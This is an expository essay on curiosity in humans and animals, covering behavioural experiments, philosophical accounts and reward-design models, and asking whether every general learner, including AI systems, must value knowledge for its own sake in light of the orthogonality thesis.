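# Curiosity in humans and other animals, and what it shows about general learners

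## The question: what curious animals could tell us about intelligence

Curiosity is a motivation to gain information or experience that is not, at that moment, a means to food, safety or another reward. Researchers have reported signs of it in people, apes, monkeys, rats, birds, octopuses and fruit flies. Its strength varies a lot, sometimes within a single species. In *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015) placed unfamiliar objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed the wild orangutans that came by. They also gave similar objects to orangutans in two zoos. The zoo orangutans approached the objects immediately. The wild ones moved closer as the objects became familiar, but avoided touching them through many encounters over several months.

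Wild and captive orangutans have the same kind of brain, so the contrast raises a question about how curiosity relates to intelligence. Aristotle thought that all men by nature desire to know. Some people go much further and argue that because clever animals are curious, any general intelligence, evolved or built, must want knowledge for its own sake. Others answer that natural selection produced curiosity only where exploring helped animals survive and reproduce. If they are right, animal curiosity is evidence about how animals live and may have little to do with intelligence as such.

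People who try to predict what advanced AI systems would want have taken up the dispute. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of such systems, reject one version of the inference. In this version, an AI would inevitably value novelty and variety because nothing that refuses to explore could be truly intelligent. But the question concerns every general learner, not only AI. A general learner is any system, living or built, that can learn to do well across many kinds of task for which neither evolution nor a designer specifically prepared it. Humans are the clearest example. A program that can only play chess is not a general learner, and rats and octopuses fall somewhere in between.

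### Wanting knowledge for itself, or for what it brings

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. A traveller who reads a railway timetable to catch a train has an instrumental goal, while an enthusiast who reads the timetables of closed lines for pleasure has a final one. An observer who saw only the reading could not tell which kind of goal each person had.

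The study of curiosity has the same ambiguity, because an agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake can still have good reasons to seek it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the standard measure of what information is worth to such an agent, which is the expected result of the best decision made with the information minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Suppose a forager wants only figs and has time to visit one tree. A nearby tree is known to have four figs, and a distant tree is equally likely to have ten or none. Without looking first, the forager should choose the distant tree, for an average of five figs. If it could look first, it would choose the distant tree when that tree had figs and the nearby one otherwise, for an average of seven. Looking is therefore worth two figs, and the forager should climb a lookout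 whenever the climb means giving up fewer than two figs. If the nearby tree had no figs, looking would not improve the decision and would be worth nothing.

Unlike this forager, an agent with an epistemic drive has a built-in motivation that makes learning or gaining information rewarding in itself. It might climb the lookout even when the view could not affect what it eats.

### What a behaviour is for, and what the animal wants

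In *To know or not to know?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) recall the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's advice that a full account of a behaviour should cover the mechanism that produces it, its development over the animal's life, its adaptive function and its evolutionary history. People most often confuse mechanism and function. The function of a behaviour is its contribution to fitness, an organism's expected reproductive success. The mechanism includes whatever motivates the animal at the time.

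Pouncing on leaves lets a kitten practise movements it will need as a hunter, which is probably why kittens evolved to do it. But the kitten pounces because it finds pouncing rewarding now, not to prepare for adulthood. A behaviour that evolved as a means can be a final goal for the animal. So showing that curiosity helps animals survive doesn't show whether they want information for its own sake, and if they do, that desire can still be useful.

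In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) asks why an octopus, which has much to learn, would need a separate desire to know if hunger and trial and error could teach it.

### The orthogonality thesis

If every general learner had to have that separate desire, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would need amending. The thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant agent could care only about calculating the decimals of pi. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Scientific curiosity is not one of these exceptions, and Bostrom lists it first among the values that people associate with human wisdom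 and should not assume a superintelligence has.

One objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that knowledge is worth having, and would therefore want it. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it. His thesis would also survive if, for instance, an agent's existing desires were strong enough to override any motivation such beliefs added.

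Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form holds that for any goal an agent could work out how to pursue, a highly intelligent agent that pursues it is possible. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially hard to build, beyond the difficulty of achieving the goal. The entry supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble planning how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat and to do useful science along the way. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way without being paid.

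The weak form is about which minds are possible, so no list of curious animals can refute it directly. A refutation would have to show that an incurious general learner cannot exist. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, starting with the argument that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised mathematical constructions and as physical systems.

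If no system could become a general learner without an epistemic drive, a highly intelligent system could value paperclips and knowledge, or human welfare and knowledge, but never paperclips alone. The weak form of the thesis would then be false for every goal that leaves out knowledge. If incurious general learners were possible but always learned more slowly than curious ones with the same resources, the weak form would hold but the strong form would fail, at least if the handicap were large. How large it would have to be is disputed. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky suggests that the thesis would count as true if a paperclip-maker could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that he had understood it to require a gap that shrinks towards zero as agents grow more sophisticated,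 and that near-certainty in the thesis would be excessive even if 50 per cent efficiency were enough.

Either finding would leave open what most of an agent's goals are. Soares (2023) argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping humans around to study would be a poor way to satisfy a curiosity drive, in response to people who expect a curious AI to do so.

### The argument from animals

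Laid out in steps, the inference from curious animals to all general learners looks like this:

1. The most intelligent animals are curious.
2. Their curiosity is a drive for information itself.
3. They have this drive because general learning needs it.
4. What general learning needs in these animals, it needs in every general learner.

Conclusion: a general learner will value knowledge as a final goal.

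The claim that intelligent animals are curious is familiar, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Nagel describes a 1966 survey in which researchers put wooden blocks, steel chains, rubber tubing and crumpled paper into the cages of more than 200 species of zoo animal. Primates showed the most interest, followed closely by carnivores. Reptiles mostly did little, apart from an Orinoco crocodile that lunged at and bit everything. Nagel points out that the objects may have suited animals with hands or a habit of chasing things, so the ranking is not a clean measure of curiosity.

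It is harder to establish that animals seek information for its own sake. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne gave two reasons to think that exploring is more than a search for food or comfort. It appears too early in life for the animal to have learned that it leads to such rewards, and animals sometimes inspect new things even when this puts them in danger or leaves them thirsty. Rats will cross a floor that gives painful shocks to reach unexplored space, even when they are neither hungry nor thirsty. Yet Berlyne credited other animals only with perceptual curiosity, an attraction to new or surprising stimuli that fades as they become familiar. He reserved epistemic curiosity, the pursuit of knowledge, for humans. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* (2025) describes epistemic curiosity as thoroughly studied in people but much less so in other animals. Someone who accepts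 the argument therefore needs either a different kind of evidence from a monkey reaching for a new toy, or a reason to treat the reaching as a simple form of wanting to know. Nagel favours the second option.

The third step of the argument moves from what animals do to why they do it, and it requires that curiosity be necessary for learning. Researchers often write as if the two were inseparable. Forss, Ciria and colleagues, in *A transdisciplinary view on curiosity beyond linguistic humans*, call curiosity a core driver of lifelong learning, and *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* (2025) describes it as critical to learning. But curiosity can drive learning in the animals that have it without being necessary for learning. Nagel thinks curiosity speeds up the gain of knowledge considerably but is "not strictly necessary for knowledge gain", since a creature looking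 only for food and water will learn whenever events violate its expectations.

The last step extends the conclusion from animals to everything else that learns. Bostrom would expect any alien that had evolved to share some animal motives, such as an interest in food or an aversion to injury. There is no such reason to expect them in an artificial mind. A reader's comment on Soares's essay illustrates the difference with the kitten, which must learn to hunt almost from scratch because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with the skills of its predecessors. If curiosity is a solution to problems like the kitten's, a learner that doesn't face them might not need it.

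### Two rival claims and what to expect from each

The third and fourth steps together amount to the requirement claim, that general intelligence needs an epistemic drive. The opposing selection claim is that evolution produced an epistemic drive only where exploration raised reproductive success. The same commenter on Soares's essay lists conditions under which exploration might do this. The surroundings must be unpredictable enough that inherited habits fall short, but not so chaotic that nothing learned stays true. The animal must be able to act on what it finds out, remember it, and live long enough for the learning to be worth the effort. If any of these conditions is missing, the commenter argues, curiosity isn't useful and doesn't emerge.

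Both claims could be true. Perhaps general learning does need the drive, and selection produced general learners only where exploring was beneficial. But the first claim would be false, and the second could still be true, if some way of life or method of construction yields a general learner for which a love of information would be useless. Advocates of the selection claim think there probably is such a way of life or method, so they expect different evidence than advocates of the first claim do.

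If the requirement claim is right, every general learner should be curious, and a single clear exception, living or built, would disprove it. If the selection claim is right, learners without curiosity should turn up where information is easy to get or where exploring does more harm than good. A clear exception to the requirement claim is hard to find. Ajuwon and colleagues report that goldfish learned how a laboratory task worked but showed no preference for advance information about their rewards. That is one task and one species, and a defender of the requirement claim can reply that a goldfish is not much of a general learner. The reply is fair only if the defender's measure of generality does not already include curiosity. Otherwise no learner without curiosity could count as general.

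Curious animals with tiny brains weaken the case for the requirement claim without contradicting it. The claim is that general intelligence needs curiosity, not that curiosity needs general intelligence, so it allows for an inquisitive fruit fly. But if curiosity appears in animals that learn very little, its presence in apes is weaker evidence that it has a special connection with intelligence. If there is such a connection, one would at least hope to see curiosity grow stronger or richer as learning becomes more general. A curious insect is unsurprising under the selection claim, because an animal with few neurons may still live where exploring is useful.

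The selection claim's most definite predictions are about danger and diet. Interest in new things should be weaker where investigating them gets animals killed, and stronger where food is varied, hidden or changeable. The commenter on Soares's essay says that herbivores are not very curious, and a grazer surrounded by grass does have little to discover about its next meal. The requirement claim is compatible with these differences as long as every general learner has some epistemic drive. A species that learns broadly but has no such drive, because its surroundings are dangerous or its food monotonous, would count against it. A lack of exploration would not be enough to show that the drive is missing, because fear can hold back an animal that is interested. Neophobia, the avoidance of new objects, foods or places, can coexist in one animal with neophilia, an attraction to them.

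Curiosity also varies within a species. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* (Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2021) reports an effect of captivity similar to that in orangutans. Hunger may matter too. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity* (Schuppli and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments suggesting that wild chimpanzees are more likely to explore a new foraging problem when they are short of energy. Such differences fit the selection claim if selection favoured a drive that rises and falls with an animal's circumstances. But anyone who argues this should specify beforehand which circumstances ought to raise it, or the claim will fit any result.

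If some members of a species lost their curiosity altogether and still learned as broadly as the rest, that would be good evidence against the claim that general learning requires curiosity. If curiosity and learning declined together, that would support the claim only somewhat, because animals also gain skills by exploring. Laumer, Kansal and colleagues (2025), in *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects*, suggest that zoo orangutans have more to draw on when they meet a new problem because they have handled things in more ways. An orangutan could gain that advantage from spare time and a supply of objects, whatever its reason for picking them up.

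## What curiosity is, and how it differs from exploration, play and hunger for reward

In the late 1930s and the 1940s, the leading theory of motivation in psychology did not treat curiosity as a separate motive. According to Clark Hull's drive theory, which *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) summarises, physical needs for food, water, sex and freedom from pain create drives, and animals repeat whatever behaviour reduces a drive. An animal wants anything else only because it has learned to. For example, a light that regularly comes on before a meal can become attractive, but only because of the meal. On this view, an exploring rat is either looking for something its body needs or following a habit that once led to something it needed.

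### Animals that worked for a look

Some evidence that fits poorly with Hull's theory was available before the theory became dominant. Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, reprinted a study in which H. W. Nissen put an electrified grid between 20 male rats and a maze full of corners, wood shavings, blocks and corks. The rats came straight from cages with plenty of food and water. In 20 minutes they crossed the grid an average of six times each. Well-fed rats that could reach only food made about three fewer crossings, and rats with plenty of water that could reach only water made about two fewer. Nissen warned that individual rats varied too much for these differences to be fully reliable.

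Nissen also suggested how someone who attributes behavior to bodily drives might explain the result. Perhaps hunger makes young animals move about, moving about leads them to food, and novelty becomes attractive by association with food.

Later experiments with monkeys made that explanation harder to believe. In 1950 Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle and no reward for solving it. The monkeys had to work six catches, clasps and levers in the right order (Nagel 2023, *Knowledge and surprise*). They kept at it until they could do so accurately, and their learning curve looked like that of animals working for food or water. Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, shut monkeys in a dim box with a door that they could open to look into the next room. They would work at the door for up to 19 hours at a stretch (Berlyne 1970, *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of a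 1966 article). A toy train attracted them more than a bowl of fruit, according to a caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*. If the view were attractive only because of a link with food, we would expect the fruit to attract them more.

Besides Berlyne's point about how early exploration begins, another problem with explaining it by learned association is that such associations normally weaken when the reward stops coming, a process known as extinction. A dog that salivates at a tone will gradually stop if the tone keeps sounding and no food arrives. Butler's monkeys got nothing but a view and carried on for hours. Animals do lose interest in a particular object, but a new object revives their exploration. If novelty were merely a learned sign of food, each new thing that brought no food should have made the next one less interesting. Nineteen hours is too short to rule out very slow extinction,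 so this argument is strongest when combined with the early onset of exploration.

Many psychologists responded by adding curiosity to the list of drives. Zuckerman, in *Theoretical Background*, describes the view that curiosity was a primary drive aroused by novel stimuli or tensions in the brain, whereas hunger came from a recurring shortage in the body. Adding this drive meant giving up the claim that all motivation begins with bodily needs, but it did not explain what a curious animal was seeking.

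### What Berlyne's subjects wanted

Berlyne distinguished perceptual from epistemic curiosity in an attempt to say what a curious individual is after. Epistemic curiosity differs in that it leads to knowledge a person can store and use in later thinking. In one experiment on it, Berlyne showed people literary quotations, each with two or three possible authors. A number beside each name supposedly showed how many of 100 teachers had chosen that author. People were more curious when there were three candidates rather than two, and when the teachers' votes were more evenly spread.

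Both changes increase uncertainty as defined in information theory, which is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible answers, where *p* is the probability of each. Two equally likely authors give an uncertainty of 1 bit, and three give about 1.58 bits. If 90 teachers chose one author and 10 the other, and the reader trusts them, the uncertainty is only about 0.47 bits. So, at least over this range, the subjects were more curious when they would learn more from an answer.

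The boundary between the two kinds is blurred. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues point out in *Curiosity-driven exploration* that a lasting memory of a new stimulus might itself count as knowledge, and that other animals acquire knowledge too. A monkey that inspects a latch may remember how it opens. That memory seems no less epistemic than a person's memory of who wrote a line of verse, unless knowledge has to be in words.

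Berlyne also distinguished specific exploration, in which an animal seeks a particular piece of information it lacks, from diversive exploration, in which it seeks novelty, complexity or change from any source, as a bored person might. He showed people pairs of figures and asked which they wanted to see again. After seeing them for a second or less, people tended to choose the more complex figure, presumably because they hadn't finished examining it. After three seconds or more, they tended to choose the simpler one, which Berlyne attributed to taste.

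Diversive exploration also depends on how stimulated the animal already is. In another of Berlyne's experiments, rats could press a bar to make a light change. In a 15-minute session, rats injected with salt water pressed it an average of 11.7 times for a novel change and 4.8 times for a familiar one. Rats on methamphetamine, a stimulant, pressed it 3.9 times for the novel change and 9.0 times for the familiar one. This reversal makes more sense if the rats wanted a comfortable amount of excitement than if they wanted a particular fact.

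Berlyne used the word curiosity only for the discomfort of lacking information, which drives specific exploration. The monkeys at Butler's door were exploring diversively, so by his definition one of the most famous demonstrations of curiosity did not show curiosity. Later writers have disagreed about whether to follow him. On the broader definition, which counts a desire for experience as well as for information, the monkeys were curious if they wanted to see the room. If a buzzer or a chance to run around would have satisfied them just as well, they wanted stimulation, and the case that they were interested in information is weaker.

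Berlyne's narrower definition keeps Hull's idea that animals act to relieve unpleasant states. Curiosity is one such state, and information relieves it as food relieves hunger. In preliminary tests, people found it more rewarding to replace a blurred picture with a clear version of it than with a clear picture of something else, as one would expect if they wanted to end a particular uncertainty.

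### Information gaps and learning progress

The economist and psychologist George Loewenstein developed this idea in 1994, proposing that curiosity arises from a gap between "what one knows and what one wishes to know". This helps explain why people say they are most curious about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer. They have no gap to close if they are already sure, and may know too little to notice one if they have no idea.

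But the definition includes a wish to know, so it describes when curiosity arises more than what it is. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), Ady, Shariff and colleagues find the notion of a gap too vague to program into a machine. They make it more precise with the philosopher Ilhan Inan's idea that a curious person has a concept of something unknown, built from familiar concepts. A reader who wonders how a dark stain got onto a white wall knows what walls and stains are, so can recognise the answer when it comes.

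One can also define curiosity by what makes information rewarding. Three candidates are novelty, surprise and learning progress. Novelty depends on how often a learner has met a stimulus, or similar ones, before. Surprise depends on how far the stimulus departs from what the learner expected. Learning progress is the rate at which the learner's predictions improve. If its average error falls from 40 per cent over one hundred guesses to 25 per cent over the next hundred, it has made 15 percentage points of progress. A learner rewarded for progress gets no reward once its error stops falling, even if the remaining error is large.

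Novelty and surprise usually go together in everyday life, but Modirshanechi and colleagues separate them with two sequences of letters. One repeats AAAB forever. The other is random, with A appearing 75 per cent of the time. B is rarer than A in both sequences, and so more novel. It is also more surprising in the random sequence, but someone who has learned the repeating pattern expects each B as confidently as each A, so neither letter is surprising there.

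Learning progress differs from both. A beginner who always guesses A will be wrong a quarter of the time with either sequence. The beginner can work out the pattern in the repeating sequence and stop making mistakes, but can never do better on the random one than by always guessing A.

The difference is clearer with a screen of random noise, an example Nagel takes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Suppose the screen has 10,000 dots, each turning black or white at random many times a second. The exact picture will almost certainly never repeat, so a learner that finds every unfamiliar picture rewarding could watch forever. (A learner that treats similar pictures as familiar would soon lose interest.) A learner that seeks surprise would also keep watching, because its best guess about each dot will always be wrong half the time. A learner that seeks progress would leave, since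 its error stays at 50 per cent. It would also leave a dark room, where it would immediately learn everything there was to learn.

Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017), in *Motivated Cognition*, argue that curiosity evolved to steer animals towards places where they can learn most, and away from tasks that are random or already familiar. Many things in nature are impossible to master, and an animal that examined everything would run out of time before it found much that was useful. Researchers have looked for this pattern in infants, who tend to prefer moderately unpredictable events.

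Adults don't always avoid randomness. Nagel describes an experiment in which Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left people in a room with pens, some of which gave a mild electric shock when clicked. Red stickers marked pens that always gave a shock, green stickers marked harmless ones, and yellow stickers marked a mix of both kinds. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green ones combined, although there was no pattern to discover. Learning progress could explain this if finding out whether a particular pen is live counts as improving a prediction. But by that standard, a viewer of the noisy screen also makes progress by learning whether a particular dot was white at a particular moment. To explain why the pens are interesting and the dots are not, proponents of the theory have to specify which predictions matter to the learner.

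Gottlieb and colleagues think curiosity is a family of mechanisms, from simple attraction to novelty or surprise to deliberate reflection on what one doesn't know. That seems more plausible than a single formula for every species. If they are right, evidence for one mechanism, such as a monkey's interest in new pictures, doesn't show that the animal has the others.

### Three philosophical accounts

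Philosophers disagree about what curiosity requires of a creature's mind, and so about which animals can be curious. Traditionally, they have defined curiosity as a desire to know something. Taken literally, this means a curious creature must be able to represent its own knowledge or learning, which is a form of metacognition, or thinking about thinking. Adult humans clearly can do this, but researchers disagree about whether even monkeys can, so rats, pigeons and bees are probably not curious by this definition.

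Peter Carruthers argues in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* that calling curiosity a desire for knowledge confuses its function with what a curious animal has in mind. The function of hunger is to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal needn't think about nutrients and may just want to eat the thing in front of it. Similarly, curiosity could lead to knowledge in an animal that had no concept of knowledge. Nagel calls curiosity a desire for knowledge and finds it in many animals, but she means that they find surprise rewarding, which leads them to learn. Her version therefore seems to escape Carruthers's objection.

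A more recent account treats curiosity as a desire-like attitude whose content is a question. Suppose a chimpanzee hears a low-ranking male threaten another chimpanzee. She ignores them if she expects the dominant animal to win, but if she thinks either is equally likely to win, she looks up to see who will. To be curious, she needs only the ideas that make up the question, not the thought "I don't know who will win". On this account, monkeys can be curious, and perhaps pigeons can too, since they might wonder when food will arrive.

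Carruthers used to defend this view and now doubts it. A young rat in an unfamiliar maze loses interest gradually as it gets to know the place, while the question "what is around here?" seems to be answered as soon as the rat finds one corner. Defenders can reply that a question often means more than its literal wording. A visitor who asks at lunchtime what is nearby wants to hear about several restaurants, not the church, so hearing about one restaurant is only a partial answer. But it is hard to believe that a rat, let alone a bee, has such a detailed question in mind. Carruthers also asks how an animal could weigh a question against its fear of an approaching bear if the question doesn't seem good or bad to it.

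Carruthers's new account explains curiosity without the question. When an animal fails to recognise something or predict what will happen, its brain produces a signal of ignorance, which automatically prompts actions such as looking, approaching and sniffing. The brain also anticipates the results of these actions and values them positively, so investigating seems attractive and can compete with eating or running away. Learning is then rewarding, and the urge to investigate shrinks as the ignorance does. On this account, mammals, birds and even insects could be curious, though Carruthers knows of no data showing that the mechanisms in insects resemble those in mammals.

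Human curiosity about the origin of the universe looks very different from sniffing. Carruthers suggests that children discover that asking questions brings rewarding answers, much as they discover what they can do with their hands, and that their interests then grow as each bit of learning makes the next more attractive. This plausibly explains how the interests develop, but a physicist who wonders about the universe may still have a question in mind. Carruthers might be right about the simplest form of curiosity, and theorists who think curiosity involves a question might be right about a later one.

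Inan denies that animals, or children who can't yet speak, have any curiosity beyond "novelty seeking, sensation seeking, or exploratory behavior". Ady and colleagues think it's hasty to assume that a creature lacks concepts because it can't communicate them.

Which of these accounts is right affects the argument that general learners will value knowledge as a final goal. On Carruthers's account, an animal can have an epistemic drive because learning rewards it, even if it doesn't represent knowledge as a goal and plan for it. Finding such a drive in rats would not show that rats want to know things in the sense that a scientist does.

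### Reflexes, mazes, hunger and play

The simplest behaviour that anyone calls curious is probably the orienting reflex, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. When a dog hears an unexpected sound, it stops what it is doing and turns its eyes, head and body towards the source. The response is innate and fades if the sound keeps repeating. Modirshanechi and colleagues consider such reactions the most fundamental form of curiosity. Carruthers's account could include them if the dog also found looking attractive and learning rewarding. But a reflex can gather information without any motivation, as when pupils widen in the dark. The dog would show curiosity more clearly if it worked to hear new sounds, as Butler's monkeys worked to open the door.

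Rats can learn a maze without a reward, but this does not by itself show that they are curious. Young rats run up and down the corridors of a new maze, sniff in the corners and form a map of it in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. They might be looking for a way out. Rats' preference for places that have changed is better evidence of curiosity. Berlyne reports that they tend to enter an alley of a maze that someone has altered since their last visit.

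A hungry animal searching for food is exploring, but it need not be curious, since it would stop if it found a meal. Yet hunger doesn't rule out curiosity. Nagel cites a 1925 study by John Dashiell of rats that had gone 24 hours without food. When they returned to their cages and found fresh bedding, they explored it before they ate. Food was in plain view, so they can hardly have been searching for it, though they may have been checking the changed cage for danger.

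Play is harder to classify, because an animal can play with or without curiosity. Gottlieb and colleagues describe curiosity as the part of intrinsic motivation that drives learning, so a kitten that pounces on leaves only because it enjoys the movement is playing without being curious. If it grows bored with a leaf that always moves in the same way and goes after one that moves unexpectedly, it is more likely to be playing out of curiosity. On the learning-progress view, even repeated pouncing on the same leaf could come from curiosity while the kitten is still getting better at predicting where its paws will land.

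## How natural selection can make exploring rewarding in itself

Natural selection should favour a motive like the kitten's only if the benefit of what the animal learns outweighs the energy it uses. One can calculate when that happens if the case is simple enough.

### When a new patch is worth trying

Suppose a forager knows a patch that yields 5 units of food a day. A nearby patch, which it has never visited, has a 0.2 probability of yielding 10 units a day and otherwise yields nothing. The yields never change, and one day in the new patch is enough to learn its yield. On that day the forager gets 2 units on average, 3 fewer than from the known patch. Afterwards it can go to whichever patch is better, so it has a one in five chance of an extra 5 units a day, an average gain of 1 unit a day. With N days left, counting today, the expected net gain from trying the new patch is (N − 1) − 3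 units, which is positive only if N is more than 4.

Now suppose that a predator near the new patch kills the forager with probability d after that day's meal. A survivor can expect 6 units a day from then on, so the risk costs an average of 6d units for each remaining day. The expected gain becomes (1 − 6d)(N − 1) − 3. If d is 0.1, the forager needs at least 9 days for the trial to pay. If d is 1/6 or more, it never pays. Here is the expected gain, in units of food, for a few cases:

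| Days left | No danger | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| 10 | +6 | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| 30 | +26 | +8.6 | −8.8 |

The longer a forager has left to live, the more worthwhile it is to explore a safe place, but the less worthwhile it is to explore a very dangerous one, because the forager would lose more by dying.

### What a short-sighted forager needs

A forager that knew these numbers and could plan ahead would choose correctly without any interest in new patches. One that compared only today's yields would always stay in the old patch, since 5 is more than 2, unless finding out what was in the new patch were worth more than 3 units to it. An innate bonus of that size would be an epistemic drive, and it would partly substitute for planning.

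The bonus has to disappear once the patch is familiar. A permanent bonus of 6 would keep the forager at an empty patch for the rest of its life, because 0 plus 6 is more than 5. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a lasting bonus can also pull artificial learners away from the best behaviour, so it should fade to zero as they come to understand their surroundings.

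Even a bonus that fades can make an animal explore when it should not. With a fixed bonus of 4, the forager tries the new patch whether or not there is a predator, even on the last day of its life, when the information is useless. Suppose that every forager in a population meets one new patch with 30 days left, and that each patch either is safe or carries a 0.2 risk of being killed. The bonus increases average food by 26 units at a safe patch and reduces it by 8.8 at a risky one, so it increases food overall if just over a quarter of the patches are safe. If reproductive success is proportional to food, selection could then favour the bonus even though it killed nearly 15 per cent of the animals that had it. A bonus that shrank at signs of a predator would do better.

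### The best reward function for a given learner

In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues generalised this kind of reasoning in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is a branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule that determines which events count as rewarding, called the reward function, is innate in animals and written by a designer in programs. Researchers usually take the reward function as given, but Singh and colleagues asked which one evolution would favour.

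Their answer depends on the learner. For a particular learner and a set *R* of reward functions that it could have, the best one is

*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)], over every *r* in *R*.

Here *h* is the history of everything the learner observes and does in its life, and *F*(*h*) is the resulting fitness. E is the average over the environments the learner might be born into, weighted by how common they are, and over chance events within each. "Arg max" means the reward function with the highest average. Evaluating a candidate means giving it to the learner, letting the learner live out its life in many environments, and averaging the fitness.

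In the patch example, the learner is a forager that compares today's yields, *R* is the set of possible bonuses, and the environments are the safe and risky patches. The best bonus is above 3 if enough patches are safe, and otherwise it is small enough that the forager stays at home.

One candidate in *R* always rewards fitness directly. If fitness is the number of offspring, this candidate rewards each birth and nothing else. The best reward function in *R* must do at least as well as this one, because this one is in *R*. It can do better if a learner that enjoys something else ends up with more offspring. An earlier paper by the same group, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), gives an example that doesn't involve curiosity. Only eating raised the simulated animal's fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one made thirst unpleasant.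 The penalty had to be about the right size, because animals that got too much reward from not being thirsty spent their time drinking.

### Learners that opened empty boxes

For their main experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two boxes stood in two of the grid's four corners, which allowed six arrangements, and each learner spent its whole life in one of them. A closed box contained food. After opening it, the learner had one time step to eat before the food escaped. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Each meal added one unit of fitness and left the learner full for one step. The rest of the time it was hungry.

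Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. Each gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and the state of the two boxes. In one version of the experiment, the learner lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did during those steps could directly raise its fitness.

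In both versions, the best reward function favoured opening boxes as well as eating. When food was always available, a hungry learner that had just opened a box received a reward of 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the other box, while all other hungry states had small negative values. When food came late, a hungry learner that had just opened a box received −0.01, compared with −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Even this negative value rewarded opening a box, because the learner was hungry almost all the time and would otherwise have received −0.05.

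As a result, the learner opened boxes before they held any food and learned the way to each one. When food appeared, the learner could start eating immediately. It ran back and forth between the two boxes, whereas a learner with the best reward function based only on food mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close. Some other reward functions led learners to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those learners often didn't stop to eat.

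The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Singh and colleagues chose the rate at which boxes closed so that running between them would be the better strategy. They also compared the candidates directly, without mutation or inheritance, so the result shows what selection would favour but not that selection would produce it. The learners had a taste for opening boxes, not for information, which the search could not have found because none of the 54,000 candidates rewarded novelty or learning.

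A second experiment included something closer to curiosity. A simulated bird lived in three short corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The bird could see the worm only on reaching it, and after each meal a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The candidate reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward of 1 − 1/*c* for each action, where *c* was the number of steps since the bird had last taken that action in that place. An action it had just taken earned nothing, and one it had last taken ten steps earlier earned 0.9. The best combination weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward function ate an average of 409 worms, compared with 61 for birds that moved at random and about one for birds rewarded only for eating.

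### Why the learner's limits matter

The birds rewarded only for eating did so badly because they assumed that what they could observe at the moment told them everything relevant, even though they could plan as far ahead as they liked. They had no record of which corridors they had checked since their last meal, so they kept expecting worms where they had once found them and got stuck. The reward for novelty prevented this by keeping birds moving.

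Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, also put a bird in the same corridors that kept track of where it had looked and took account of what it might find out when it planned. It ate about 0.115 worms per step over a long run, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best novelty reward. So the novelty reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

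They also varied how far ahead the birds could plan, this time letting them see the worm, which was at most eight steps away. Birds that did not plan moved at random, and no reward function could help them. Birds that planned eight or more steps ahead did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. The novelty reward helped birds that planned between one and seven steps ahead, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner with no limits would never gain from a reward function that differed from its designer's goal.

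The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, quoted by Singh and colleagues, make a similar point about people. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants if that were their only goal. Real people lack that understanding, so selection made eating and sex rewarding too. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity differs from hunger only in degree, in that its connection with reproduction is less direct.

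This explains why selection might give animals an epistemic drive, but it also gives a reason to doubt that general intelligence needs one, because the bonus for exploring adds less the better a learner plans and remembers. Whether artificial learners must share animals' limits is a separate question.

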